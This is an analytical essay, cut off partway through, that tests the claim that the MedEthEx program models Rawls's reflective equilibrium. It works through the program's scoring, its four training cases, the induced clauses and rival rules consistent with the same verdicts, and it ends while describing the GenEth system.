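# Inducing moral principles from judged cases as a computational model of reflective equilibrium

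## Reflective equilibrium and the claim that a machine can carry it out

Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding which moral principles to accept. A person starts from moral judgments she already makes, looks for general principles that would account for them, and changes the judgments or the principles until the two agree. The name also refers to the resulting agreement. The philosopher John Rawls made the method standard, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* it is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. In 2006 the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented MedEthEx, a program that learns a principle of medical ethics from cases that ethicists have judged. They said their procedure was essentially Rawls's.

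*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) includes a case that illustrates the kind of conflict reflective equilibrium is meant to settle. A patient with incurable cancer refuses further chemotherapy, which would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. Suppose his doctor holds that she must accept any refusal by a competent adult, but also thinks she ought to try again to change this patient's mind. The second thought is a verdict, a judgment about which action is right in a particular case, and it contradicts her principle.

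To remove the contradiction, she can change the principle, perhaps by limiting it to refusals by patients who understand the facts. Or she can keep the principle and give up the verdict, having decided that her urge to try again was only reluctance to let a patient choose badly. Both options are consistent, so which she should choose depends on what else she believes and how firmly, and most of the method concerns that choice.

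### Judgments, principles and two kinds of agreement

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments that a person makes calmly, without hesitation, with adequate information, and with no stake in the answer. He discards other judgments because they are likely to be mistaken or to reflect the person's own interests. The doctor's verdict about the cancer patient may qualify as a considered judgment. So may a general conviction, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, which Rawls treats as a provisional fixed point.

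These conditions concern how a person reaches a judgment and don't restrict its content, so she can meet all of them and still be badly wrong. Defenders of the method mostly accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think good judgments should be separated from bad ones later in the process, when all the relevant theory can be considered.

A principle is a general rule that specifies which action is right across many cases. Considered judgments can be general too, but a person believes her judgments, whereas a principle is a proposed description of her moral outlook that she can examine for a long time without believing.

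In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person has found principles that match her initial judgments, with only minor changes to those judgments. The doctor reaches it if she adds an exception for misinformed refusals, finds that the new principle fits her other verdicts and stops there. She then has a tidier account of what she already thought. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she must also weigh rival principles and the arguments for them, and bring in background theories, which are moral or non-moral theories that bear on a principle independently of the verdicts it fits. In the doctor's case, these would include a theory of what makes a choice autonomous and psychological findings about denial in the gravely ill. Everything is open to revision, and her outlook may survive nearly intact or change radically.

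Rawls had no doubt that moral philosophy seeks wide reflective equilibrium, but he doubted that anyone can reach it, since nobody can examine every possible principle and argument. In his own book he settled for comparing his theory of justice with a few familiar rivals. A program that falls short of the ideal is in the same position as every philosopher, so the useful question is whether it does any of the work that distinguishes wide reflective equilibrium from narrow.

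### From Goodman to Rawls

The best-known early statement of mutual adjustment, in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns logic. Goodman asked what justifies a rule of deductive inference. He answered that we give up a rule if it licenses inferences we refuse to draw, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change, and that neither rules nor inferences need any justification beyond the resulting fit. He admitted that this looks circular but replied that "this circle is a virtuous one", a line quoted in the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. He then treated induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, the same way. Rawls cited these pages in a footnote when he introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in 1971.

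Rawls's work on the problem predates Goodman's book. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests. The Andersons cite this paper for reflective equilibrium.

Rawls first selects competent moral judges by their intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy, not by their opinions. He then selects their considered judgments, under stricter conditions than he set in 1971. The judgment must concern an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. The judge must feel certain of it, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way. The judge must not have reached it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, because judgments derived from a principle can't fairly test it. Rawls then looks for what he calls an explication, a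 set of principles such that any competent person who applied them consistently to the same cases would reach the same judgments, case by case.

Explication, or capturing the considered judgments of competent judges, is only one of the four reasons the *Outline* gives for accepting principles as justified. Competent judges should also come to accept the principles after free criticism and discussion. The principles should resolve existing disputes and new hard cases in a way that nearly all such judges find acceptable. Finally, people should, on reflection, keep the principles and reject as mistaken some of the judgments that conflict with them.

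Two remarks in the paper bear on machines. Rawls writes that "there are no mechanical methods of discovery" for reasonable principles, and near the end he warns readers not to mistake his procedure for a way of finding them, but to read it as "the procedure of justification stated in reverse". A learning program that extracts an explication from judged cases therefore does, in a small domain, something for which Rawls thought there was no recipe. The first remark is not a fair objection to the program, because Rawls cares how a principle fares once somebody has it, whether they came by it through ingenuity, luck or software. But the program's contribution comes before the part Rawls regarded as his method, as the second remark makes clear.

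The *Outline* also compares ethics with inductive logic. For Rawls, the counterpart of a moral principle is a rule for weighing evidence, which logicians check against people's intuitive sense of what is credible. He is not describing the inference of a general law from observations, though the comparison is easy to misread that way now that programs induce principles from cases.

In 1971 Rawls wrote that he was following the general point of view of the early paper. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, holds that the two accounts still differ significantly, and that the absence of the term "reflective equilibrium" from the first is the least important difference. Rawls introduces the term when he explains how to describe the "original position", an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own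 place in society. If the principles they would choose clash with our considered judgments, we can change the description of the situation or revise the judgments. We go back and forth until the principles and judgments match. Rawls calls the result an equilibrium because principles and judgments coincide, and reflective because "we know to what principles our judgments conform and the premises of their derivation".

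The distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium is implicit in the 1971 book, as Mikhail notes, but Rawls made it explicit only later, in *The Independence of Moral Theory*. The *Outline*, on which the Andersons rely, contains neither the distinction nor the term "reflective equilibrium". This is not a serious fault in itself, since Rawls described his later account as continuous with the *Outline*. But a fair test of the Andersons' claim has to consider both the *Outline*, which they cite, and the later account, whose name they use.

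### Duties that conflict

The Andersons came to Rawls with a particular problem, which they had inherited from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) Ross rejected the idea that morality rests on one absolute principle. He proposed several prima facie duties instead. A prima facie duty is a duty that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the situation. Ross listed seven, and allowed that others might alter the list:

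- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or bringing about good
- nonmaleficence, or not causing harm
- self-improvement

Anderson and Anderson (2009) give an everyday example in their *Philosophy Now* article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. You have promised your elderly parents to clear their gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down rings to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to clear the gutters, gratitude is a reason to give the lift, and beneficence is a reason to do either. Ross's list identifies these duties but doesn't determine which errand you should choose.

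Ross gave some rough guidance, such as that avoiding harm generally weighs more than doing good. Otherwise, he thought a person must study the situation until she forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more binding, as the teaching notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quote him. Anderson and colleagues reject this because, they argue, someone who may settle every conflict by intuition can rationalise whatever she feels like doing by declaring the convenient duty the stronger one. They want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they think Ross's theory can fail every one of these requirements without a decision procedure.

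The charge of inconsistency seems too strong. Ross distinguishes a prima facie duty from a duty proper, which is what one actually ought to do, so two prima facie duties can conflict without implying that one action is both right and wrong. The complaint about incompleteness stands, at least for anyone who wants to write a program, because a machine cannot execute the instruction "form a considered opinion."

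They first attempted a procedure in medicine, where they expected ethicists to agree more than elsewhere in applied ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), work with four prima facie duties. Three come from Ross's list (beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice), and the fourth is respect for the patient's autonomy. They too give no rule for resolving conflicts between duties. MedEthEx leaves out justice and covers only the kind of dilemma the cancer patient presents. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommends, and the professional must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

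### What the Andersons claimed

In the central sentence of their 2006 paper, Anderson and colleagues write that their method "essentially adopts John Rawls' reflective equilibrium approach to creating and refining ethical principles". They find or create dilemmas in which duties conflict and on which ethicists agree. They then abstract a principle from those cases using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Finally, they test the principle on further cases and refine it as needed to reflect what ethicists think about them.

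After training on four cases, the program arrived at a principle that they put into words as follows: a health professional should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They call this a philosophically interesting result that "gives credence to Rawls' method of reflective equilibrium".

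In a milder formulation three years later, Anderson and Anderson write that Rawls's approach "inspired" their solution. They summarise his approach as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisations on further cases, and repeating the process until a principle agrees with intuition. In this summary only the principle is revised, but even Rawls's 1951 paper allows judgments to change, since its fourth test is whether a principle can get people to withdraw a judgment. The article does, however, make a stronger claim than the earlier paper about the value of the result. It presents the learned principle as implicit in the ethicists' consensus but never before explicitly stated, and offers this as evidence that machine learning can discover new principles in ethics.

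Part of the argument for using a machine comes from JEREMY, an earlier program by Anderson and colleagues. Named for Jeremy Bentham, it adds up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would probably cause. Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program might follow Bentham's theory better than a person does, because it can calculate strictly where a person estimates, stay impartial, and consider every possible action. They nevertheless abandoned the theory because it would permit killing one person to save five. In this small example of reflective equilibrium, a verdict conflicted with a principle, and they rejected the principle. They did this reflecting themselves, before MedEthEx was given any cases.

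### Three strengths of the claim

"Essentially adopts", "inspired by" and "gives credence to" are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest reading is that the program borrows a step of the method. People who seek reflective equilibrium generalise from cases and amend the generalisation when a new case contradicts it. The program likewise produces a general rule from verdicts and changes the rule when a further verdict contradicts it. We can confirm this by inspecting the program, without deciding whether the rule is a good one. The phrase "inspired by" commits the Andersons to no more than this.

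"Essentially adopts" suggests that the program models the whole method, or nearly all of it. To support that claim, one would need a different kind of evidence, such as the system withdrawing a verdict because a principle seems more credible, comparing rival principles on grounds other than their fit with the verdicts, or using a theory from outside the set of cases to support or reject a rule. One would also look for someone who knows which principles her judgments conform to and why, since Rawls included that knowledge in the meaning of "reflective". A perfect fit between principle and verdicts is not evidence of any of these. Rawls remarks that we may want to change our considered judgments once we see the principles behind them, even when those principles fit perfectly, whereas a learning program stops when the fit is perfect.

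On the strongest reading of the claim, the program's output has whatever justification reflective equilibrium confers, so a hospital could cite the method as a reason to trust the rule. The Andersons come close to saying this but never state it outright. The advisor built on MedEthEx presents an action as "the ethically correct action", which Anderson and colleagues explain as the action consistent with the system's training. Consistency with training amounts to correctness only if the training verdicts are sound and the step from them to the rule is too.

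The credibility of an induced rule depends on the quality of the verdicts behind it and on the criticism it has to survive afterwards, both of which lie outside the program's step from verdicts to rule. Suppose the doctors at a hospital fear lawsuits and therefore judge, case after case, that one should press every reluctant patient to accept treatment. If MedEthEx were given their verdicts, it would return a rule that covers all of them, and that rule would be as good a generalisation as the one MedEthEx actually found. It would still deserve no trust, for the reason the *Outline* gives when it observes how little confidence we would have in principles that captured the judgments of people under duress.

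The Andersons have a partial answer. Under the first of Rawls's four reasons, a principle gains support by capturing considered judgments, and the Andersons took their verdicts from bioethicists who they believe agree. Covering only one kind of dilemma is no objection, since Rawls expected explications of limited areas and said that ethics must work "piece by piece". If the verdicts are considered judgments, the learned principle has some support, but that support comes from the verdicts and is only one of the four reasons.

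The verdicts in the published cases may not be independent of the principle that the program learned from them. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the correct answer is to accept his refusal. Anderson and colleagues justify this answer by the general rule that a health worker must respect a fully autonomous decision by a competent adult. Under the principle that the program later learned, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. If the ethicists reached their verdict by applying the rule, the program recovered part of what they had put in, and the agreement between principle and verdict is the kind that Rawls excluded as circular in 1951. His ban on hypothetical cases would also exclude the researchers' invented dilemmas, but this objection is weaker because his 1971 account does not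 repeat the ban and moral philosophers now routinely use invented cases.

To say that the result "gives credence" to Rawls's method is to take the program's success as evidence that the method is sound. This assumes that the program models the whole method, because a plausible output can support reflective equilibrium only if reflective equilibrium produced it. If the program carries out only one step of the method, its success supports only the practice of generalising from expert verdicts, which is much less controversial.

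Even a program that modelled the method completely would not necessarily inherit its justification, and the same doubt applies to people who follow the method. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the idea of wide equilibrium, and the early Rawls held that following the method makes a person's views reasonable or justified. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon is more cautious. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we can grant that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that she is justified in accepting the principles she ends with, let alone that the principles are justified. He would have us ask whether she began from different judgments, adjusted them differently, or considered different principles than we did. MedEthEx's makers chose its duties, cases and experts, so anyone who follows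 Scanlon's advice will have to examine those choices as well as the program.

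## How a principle is induced from four judged cases

MedEthEx addresses only whether a health professional should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The learning program works from six numbers that a person has assigned to the case, not from a description of the patient, so that person has done some of the moral thinking before the induction begins.

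### Scoring a refusal

The numbers record how far each of the two actions satisfies or violates three duties: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. On Anderson and colleagues' scale, −2 is a serious violation, 0 means the duty is not at stake, and +2 is the fullest satisfaction.

Accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence if it will probably lead to severe harm that treatment could have prevented, −1 if it will lead to some harm, and 0 if it will lead to none. Trying again scores the same number with the opposite sign. Beneficence works the same way, but the number measures how much the treatment would have improved the patient's quality of life. Neither duty can favour accepting, because the dilemma presupposes that the treatment would do the patient good or at worst make no difference.

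Accepting always scores higher on autonomy than trying again. Trying again scores −1, because the professional is resisting the patient's wishes without forcing anything on him. Accepting scores +2 if she believes that his decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient sufficiently understands his illness and what will happen without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears that will probably pass.

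The six numbers make up the case profile. An expert supplies them along with the verdict. Scoring takes judgment, because each number has to combine how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. The expert must also decide what counts as a harm and what counts as a missed benefit, and that decision matters a good deal in the case of the cancer patient.

### The four verdicts

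Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. They took the right answers from the project's ethicist and from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose *Deciding for Others* (1989) discusses decisions made on behalf of patients. According to these answers, the professional should accept the religious patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic (case 1) and try again with the cancer patient (case 3).

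In the second case, a patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is less than fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it. In the fourth case, a patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him for it, his career and social life have suffered, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. He refuses simple and safe surgery. His doctor thinks that the refusal comes from depression and that the operation could transform his life, so she should try again to change his mind.

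The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Verdict | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Virus symptoms | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Facial growth | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

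A duty differential is one action's score on a duty minus the other's. The last column gives the right action's score minus the wrong action's, so a positive number means the duty favors the right action. In the antibiotic case, two duties count against the right action as strongly as the scale allows, and only autonomy supports it.

The program also needs negative examples, which Anderson and colleagues produced by swapping the two actions in each case. If accepting is preferable to trying again in the antibiotic case, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, and the differentials +4, +4, −3 become a negative example. The program therefore trains on eight examples, but the four negative ones add no information beyond the original four verdicts.

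### Finding a rule that covers the right examples

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains the technique with a toy problem about who is happy. Alice is a lego builder who enjoys lego, and she is happy. Bob is a lego builder who doesn't enjoy it, Claire is an estate agent who does, Dave is an estate agent who doesn't, and none of the three is happy. The rule "lego builders are happy" fails because it covers Bob. "Estate agents are happy" fails because it leaves out Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" covers only Alice.

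A rule is complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. The basic form of the technique requires only these two properties, and many rules may have both. A system therefore needs an inductive bias, which restricts the rules it considers and the order in which it considers them. Cropper and Dumančić point out that every kind of machine learning has such a bias, and that without one the number of possible rules is infinite.

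MedEthEx learns a rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. It considers only rules made of clauses joined by "or", where each clause sets a lower bound on each of the three differentials. If the differentials meet all the bounds in any one clause, the first action is preferable to the second. The program starts with the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other, which covers all the negative examples as well as the positive ones. It then adds and tightens clauses until only the positive examples remain covered.

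After the four cases it had these clauses:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | What it amounts to in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | Accept a refusal that leads to no harm and at most some lost benefit |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and leads to any harm |
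| 4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and forfeits a great benefit |

A bound of −4 excludes nothing, because no differential can be lower. Clauses 3 and 4 together form the principle that the Andersons state in words, and clauses 1 and 2 cover the remaining refusals, which the professional should accept.

To use the principle, a clinician answers questions about her patient, and the advisor's interface converts the answers into a profile. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and checks whether the differences satisfy any clause, then repeats this with the actions reversed. For the cancer patient, subtracting the scores for accepting from those for trying again gives +2, +2, −2, which satisfies clause 3. The reverse subtraction gives −2, −2, +2, which satisfies no clause, so the advice is to try again.

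Clause 3 shows how the program sets bounds. The clause must cover the cancer case (+2, +2, −2) and exclude the negative example from the virus case (0, +2, −2). These have the same differentials for beneficence and autonomy, so only a bound on nonmaleficence can separate them, and the program sets a minimum of 1. The negative example from the antibiotic case (+4, +4, −3) satisfies that bound, but a minimum of −2 on autonomy excludes it. The other two negative examples already fail the bound on nonmaleficence. The program doesn't set a bound on beneficence because the data don't require one.

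The other clauses follow the same pattern. Every bound that rules anything out is exactly one point above the value in some negative example, so each clause extends as far as the examples permit. Anderson and colleagues describe their implementation as biased towards constraining the fewest differentials. They call the space that clause 2 covers "somewhat speculative" and would cut it back if a counterexample turned up.

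### Eighteen profiles and twelve easy answers

The scoring allows only 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 profiles. A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, the harm from accepting it can be none, some or severe, and the lost benefit can be none, some or great. Anderson and Anderson report that the right answers to four of these profiles were enough for the program to find a principle that gives the right answers to the other 14.

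The clauses give an answer for every profile and never recommend both actions at once. By the 2006 paper's count, clause 1 covers eight profiles beyond its training case, clause 2 covers one and clause 3 covers five. Those fourteen are all the profiles outside the training cases, so clause 4 covers only the facial growth case, for which the program created it.

How much the program achieved depends on how many of the fourteen answers already follow from the four verdicts. The Andersons don't say which ones do, but the table of cases is small enough to work it out by hand. The calculation needs just one assumption, that having more at stake for the patient never weakens the case for trying again. It is equally hard to deny that full autonomy never strengthens that case, but adding this assumption doesn't settle any more of the answers.

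In the antibiotic case, the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the professional should accept it even though the harm is severe and the lost benefit great. If she should accept a refusal when the patient will die, she should also accept one when he stands to lose less, so the same answer follows for the other eight fully autonomous profiles. The 2009 article uses one of these as its worked example. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but this time the complications are unlikely to be severe. The program gives the right answer, but so would anyone who had heard the first case and agreed with the verdict.

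The refusals that are not fully autonomous form a grid of nine, with three training cases in it.

| | No lost benefit | Some lost benefit | Great lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept (follows from case 2) | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| **Some harm** | Open | Try again (case 3) | Try again (follows from cases 3 and 4) |
| **Severe harm** | Open | Try again (follows from case 3) | Try again (follows from cases 3 and 4) |

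Here the verdicts settle four more profiles, bringing the total to twelve of fourteen. The other two are refusals that are not fully autonomous and lead to some or severe harm but no lost benefit. The verdicts on the cancer patient and the man with the growth can't settle them because both patients stood to lose a benefit, and the verdict on the virus patient can't because he faced no harm.

The assumption is also built into the program, because a clause made of lower bounds can never stop applying when a duty comes to favour the action more strongly. Anderson and colleagues call the corresponding inference common sense when they explain clause 1. Any set of lower-bound clauses that fits the eight training examples must therefore give the same twelve answers, whatever learning algorithm produced it. So if ethicists agree with those answers, that is evidence that their verdicts are orderly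 and that the scores capture what they care about, but it is hardly evidence that the program is good at finding principles.

### Three rules that fit the same verdicts

Since severe harm is a stronger reason to try again than some harm, there are three ways to fill in the two open profiles. Each gives a complete rule for refusals that are not fully autonomous and fits all four verdicts.

| Try again if accepting would involve | Some harm, no lost benefit | Severe harm, no lost benefit |
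|---|---|---|
| any harm, or a great loss of benefit (the MedEthEx principle) | Try again | Try again |
| levels of harm and lost benefit that add up to two or more | Accept | Try again |
| a great loss of benefit, or some loss of benefit together with harm | Accept | Accept |

The second rule counts "some" as one and "severe" or "great" as two, and treats harm and lost benefit as equally important. The third treats lost benefit as more important, since harm alone never justifies a second attempt.

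These rules are roughly about preventive medicine. Suppose a man who feels well refuses tablets for high blood pressure because of a false rumour about side effects. The tablets won't make him feel better, but without them he will probably have a stroke. By the third rule, his doctor should accept the refusal. Few doctors would agree, and MedEthEx gives the more sensible answer, but the third rule is still consistent with the four verdicts.

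Milder cases are harder to judge. Suppose the tablets would only prevent a few days of slight discomfort. The MedEthEx principle requires the doctor to try again, although in the virus case she was right to accept an equally ill-informed refusal of a medicine that would relieve similar symptoms. People who see a real moral difference between letting a person come to harm and failing to make him better will accept this, but others will prefer the second rule, which the training verdicts support equally well.

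Anderson and colleagues think that their principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence, and Anderson and Anderson repeat the point three years later. The principle does treat some harm as enough for a second attempt and some lost benefit as not enough. But this asymmetry depends entirely on the profile with some harm and no lost benefit, which is one of the two that the verdicts leave open. The program filled it in by omitting a bound on beneficence that no example required. The support for Ross therefore comes from the way the program searches, not from the verdicts.

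This is a small instance of what Goodman called the new riddle of induction. The observed cases fit more than one generalisation, so choosing between the generalisations requires something other than the cases. The program produced the rule that is simplest in its own language. The MedEthEx principle needs four clauses to cover all 18 profiles, while the rule that favours benefit needs five and the rule with equal weights needs six. In ordinary arithmetic, though, the rule with equal weights is just "add the two levels and try again at two or more", which is about as simple as a rule can be. Which rule is simplest depends on the language used to write the rules, and the Andersons chose to write them as lower bounds on differentials. It is also not obvious that a shorter rule about when to press a patient is more likely to be right.

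A more cautious learner could have used the same language and examples but set each bound at the value in the training case, so that a clause covered only profiles at least as favourable to the action as one already judged. That version gives the right answer in sixteen profiles and no answer in the other two. Withholding an answer in those two would have suited the Andersons' plans for an advisor, which is supposed to pass a decision to the human user where experts haven't settled it.

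*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) still describes MedEthEx as deriving decision rules from biomedical ethicists' intuitions in training cases. This is accurate for sixteen of the eighteen answers, but for the two that make the principle interesting, the rule comes from the learner's bias.

### How one case could have closed the gap

Changing one case would have been enough to get the full result. Suppose the Andersons had replaced the cancer case with a refusal that was not fully autonomous and led to some harm but no loss of benefit, and ethicists had judged that the doctor should try again. By the same reasoning as before, the four verdicts would then have implied the MedEthEx principle's verdict in all fourteen other profiles.

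This is largely due to how the Andersons scored the cancer case. They count the man's earlier death as some harm, and the lost chance of a somewhat longer life as a violation of beneficence. These look like one loss described twice. If they had counted it only as a harm, the case would have had the missing profile and filled the gap. Counting it only as a lost benefit would have given the case the same profile as the virus case but the opposite verdict, and no rule could have fitted both. So the content of the principle depends on how someone divided this loss between two duties before the program ran. The choice of those duties was also a theoretical commitment.

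### Could weights do the job instead?

Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because they thought that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results was not expressive enough. They were right on their scale, where no positive weights fit even the antibiotic and cancer verdicts. If *n*, *b* and *a* are the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. The cancer verdict requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and therefore 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together, these require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive.

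The failure comes more from the scale than from weighing. Full autonomy earns just one point more than partial autonomy, yet in the antibiotic case it has to outweigh a man's death. A model that gives full autonomy a special role avoids this problem. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, build such a model and regard the Andersons' work as perhaps the closest to their own. In their model a reason for or against an action has a weight, but other facts can raise, lower or cancel that weight. One could represent full autonomy as a fact that cancels every reason for trying again, and simple weights would then reproduce the MedEthEx principle, with harm counting for twice as much as lost benefit. Different weights would reproduce the rule that treats them equally. The four verdicts don't settle which set of weights to use, just as they didn't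 settle which rule to use.

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It then keeps the better sets, mixes them, changes some values at random, and repeats the process for a hundred rounds. They trained it on 200 cases and tested it on 300 others. It got roughly 90 per cent of the test cases right with 50 relevant considerations, and well above 80 per cent with 100.

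That is a harder test than MedEthEx's, because the answers to the unseen cases don't follow from the training cases by common sense. But no ethicist judged the cases. Alcaraz and colleagues generated both the cases and the right answers from their own weights, so they knew in advance that a model of this form would fit. Their experiments show that the algorithm can recover much of such a structure when it exists. They don't show whether bioethicists' verdicts have one, and four real verdicts may be better evidence of that than 500 synthetic ones.

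### Does the result give credence to Rawls's method?

The program produced a valuable principle, which the Andersons believe to be new and which is short enough for a clinician to read and dispute. Cropper and Dumančić quote earlier researchers in the field, who said that a scientific theory has to be "understandable and open to critical analysis" as well as fit the data. The MedEthEx principle meets that standard, while a large set of numerical weights might not. A doctor who reads "any violation of nonmaleficence" can immediately ask whether a trivial harm counts, and that question suggests the second rule in the table.

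The Andersons argue that the result supports reflective equilibrium because the principle is plausible and they tested it on further cases. The test is the weak point of this argument, because twelve of the fourteen further answers would have been the same under any rule the program could have learned. The other two depended on which rule it learned. If ethicists judged cases with those two profiles and agreed with the program, that would be a real but small success. The Andersons state that the principle is correct for all fourteen, but neither of the two articles describes a case with either profile, so a reader can't tell who judged such cases or how firmly.

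The plausibility of the principle is weak evidence as well. The same verdicts fit a rule that would have a doctor give up on the man with high blood pressure, and only the program's search bias excluded that rule. Rawls's method contains no such bias. If a person following it noticed that three principles fit her verdicts equally well, she would have to compare them by considering new cases and whether harm and lost benefit differ in moral weight.

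The Andersons might appeal to Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) suggests that they may be adopting his theory, or that their approach may rest on an empirical claim that nobody can evaluate until someone identifies valid principles independently of expert opinion. Even on Ross's view, though, a scientist whose observations fitted three hypotheses would look for an observation that distinguishes between them before announcing support for one. Here that takes one question to a bioethicist, or two if the first answer is "accept".

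Anderson and colleagues' program can modify a clause that a further case contradicts, which they describe as being in the spirit of reflective equilibrium. In the run they report, no case after the fourth contradicted the learned principle, so it did not have to change.

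## What gives way when a verdict and a principle conflict

Suppose a fifth case had contradicted the MedEthEx principle. Take the man who, because of a false rumour, refuses tablets that would only prevent a few days of slight discomfort. The principle requires his doctor to try again, but suppose the ethicists all agree that she should leave him alone.

A person who follows Rawls's method can resolve a conflict between a verdict and a principle by amending the principle, correcting a bad description of the case, or withdrawing the verdict. The Andersons' programs amend principles automatically and improve descriptions with an ethicist's help. It is less clear whether they allow for withdrawing a verdict. This question matters more, because without that option mutual adjustment is no different from fitting a rule to data.

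### Amending the principle

When a principle leaves out a case it should cover, or covers one it shouldn't, Anderson and colleagues refine the principle. They don't consider that the verdict might be wrong.

In the tablets case, the differentials for accepting are −2, 0, +2 (nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy), and those for trying again are +2, 0, −2. Clause 3 of the learned principle supports trying again whenever a refusal is not fully autonomous and leads to any harm, so it now covers the tablets case, which is a negative example. It must still cover the cancer case, at +2, +2, −2. The two cases differ only on beneficence, so the program has to add a lower bound of 1 on beneficence. Clause 3 then applies only to refusals that lead to harm and also lose the patient some benefit.

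This removes the wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one, because no clause yet supports accepting. A new clause has to exclude the negative examples from the cancer and facial growth cases, and only a bound on beneficence can exclude the cancer example. It also needs a bound on autonomy to exclude the negative examples from the virus and antibiotic cases. The clause "beneficence differential ≥ −1 and autonomy differential ≥ −1" meets these requirements. No example requires a bound on nonmaleficence, so a learner biased toward few bounds, such as MedEthEx, would leave it out.

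Without that bound, the clause covers severe harm as well as slight harm. For the man who refuses tablets for high blood pressure and will probably have a stroke, the differentials for accepting his refusal are −4, 0, +2. These satisfy the new clause, and the narrowed clause 3 no longer supports trying again. The program's advice to his doctor therefore changes from pressing him to accepting his refusal, although the ethicists have changed only their opinion about a few days of discomfort.

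One more verdict would repair the damage, as the Andersons could reply. If the ethicists judged the stroke case and said "try again", the program would have to bound the new clause and add another. But somebody would first have to notice that the case needed judging, and the program does not report that its advice there has just reversed.

### Changing the description of the cases

An ethicist who saw that result might doubt the scores, because MedEthEx's scale rates both a few days of discomfort and the loss of several months of life as "some harm". MedEthEx fixes its duties and scales in advance, but the Andersons later built a program that can change them.

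*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a system that begins with no duties. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, and then a series of judged cases. For each case, she lists the ethically relevant features of the actions, such as harm or respect for autonomy, rates how strongly each is present or absent, and marks the right action. If a feature is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it, and in the opposite situation, a duty to minimise it. It then learns clauses made of lower bounds on duty differentials, much as MedEthEx does.

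The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver, and they give six cases of it. The example has five features: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Case | Situation | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control |
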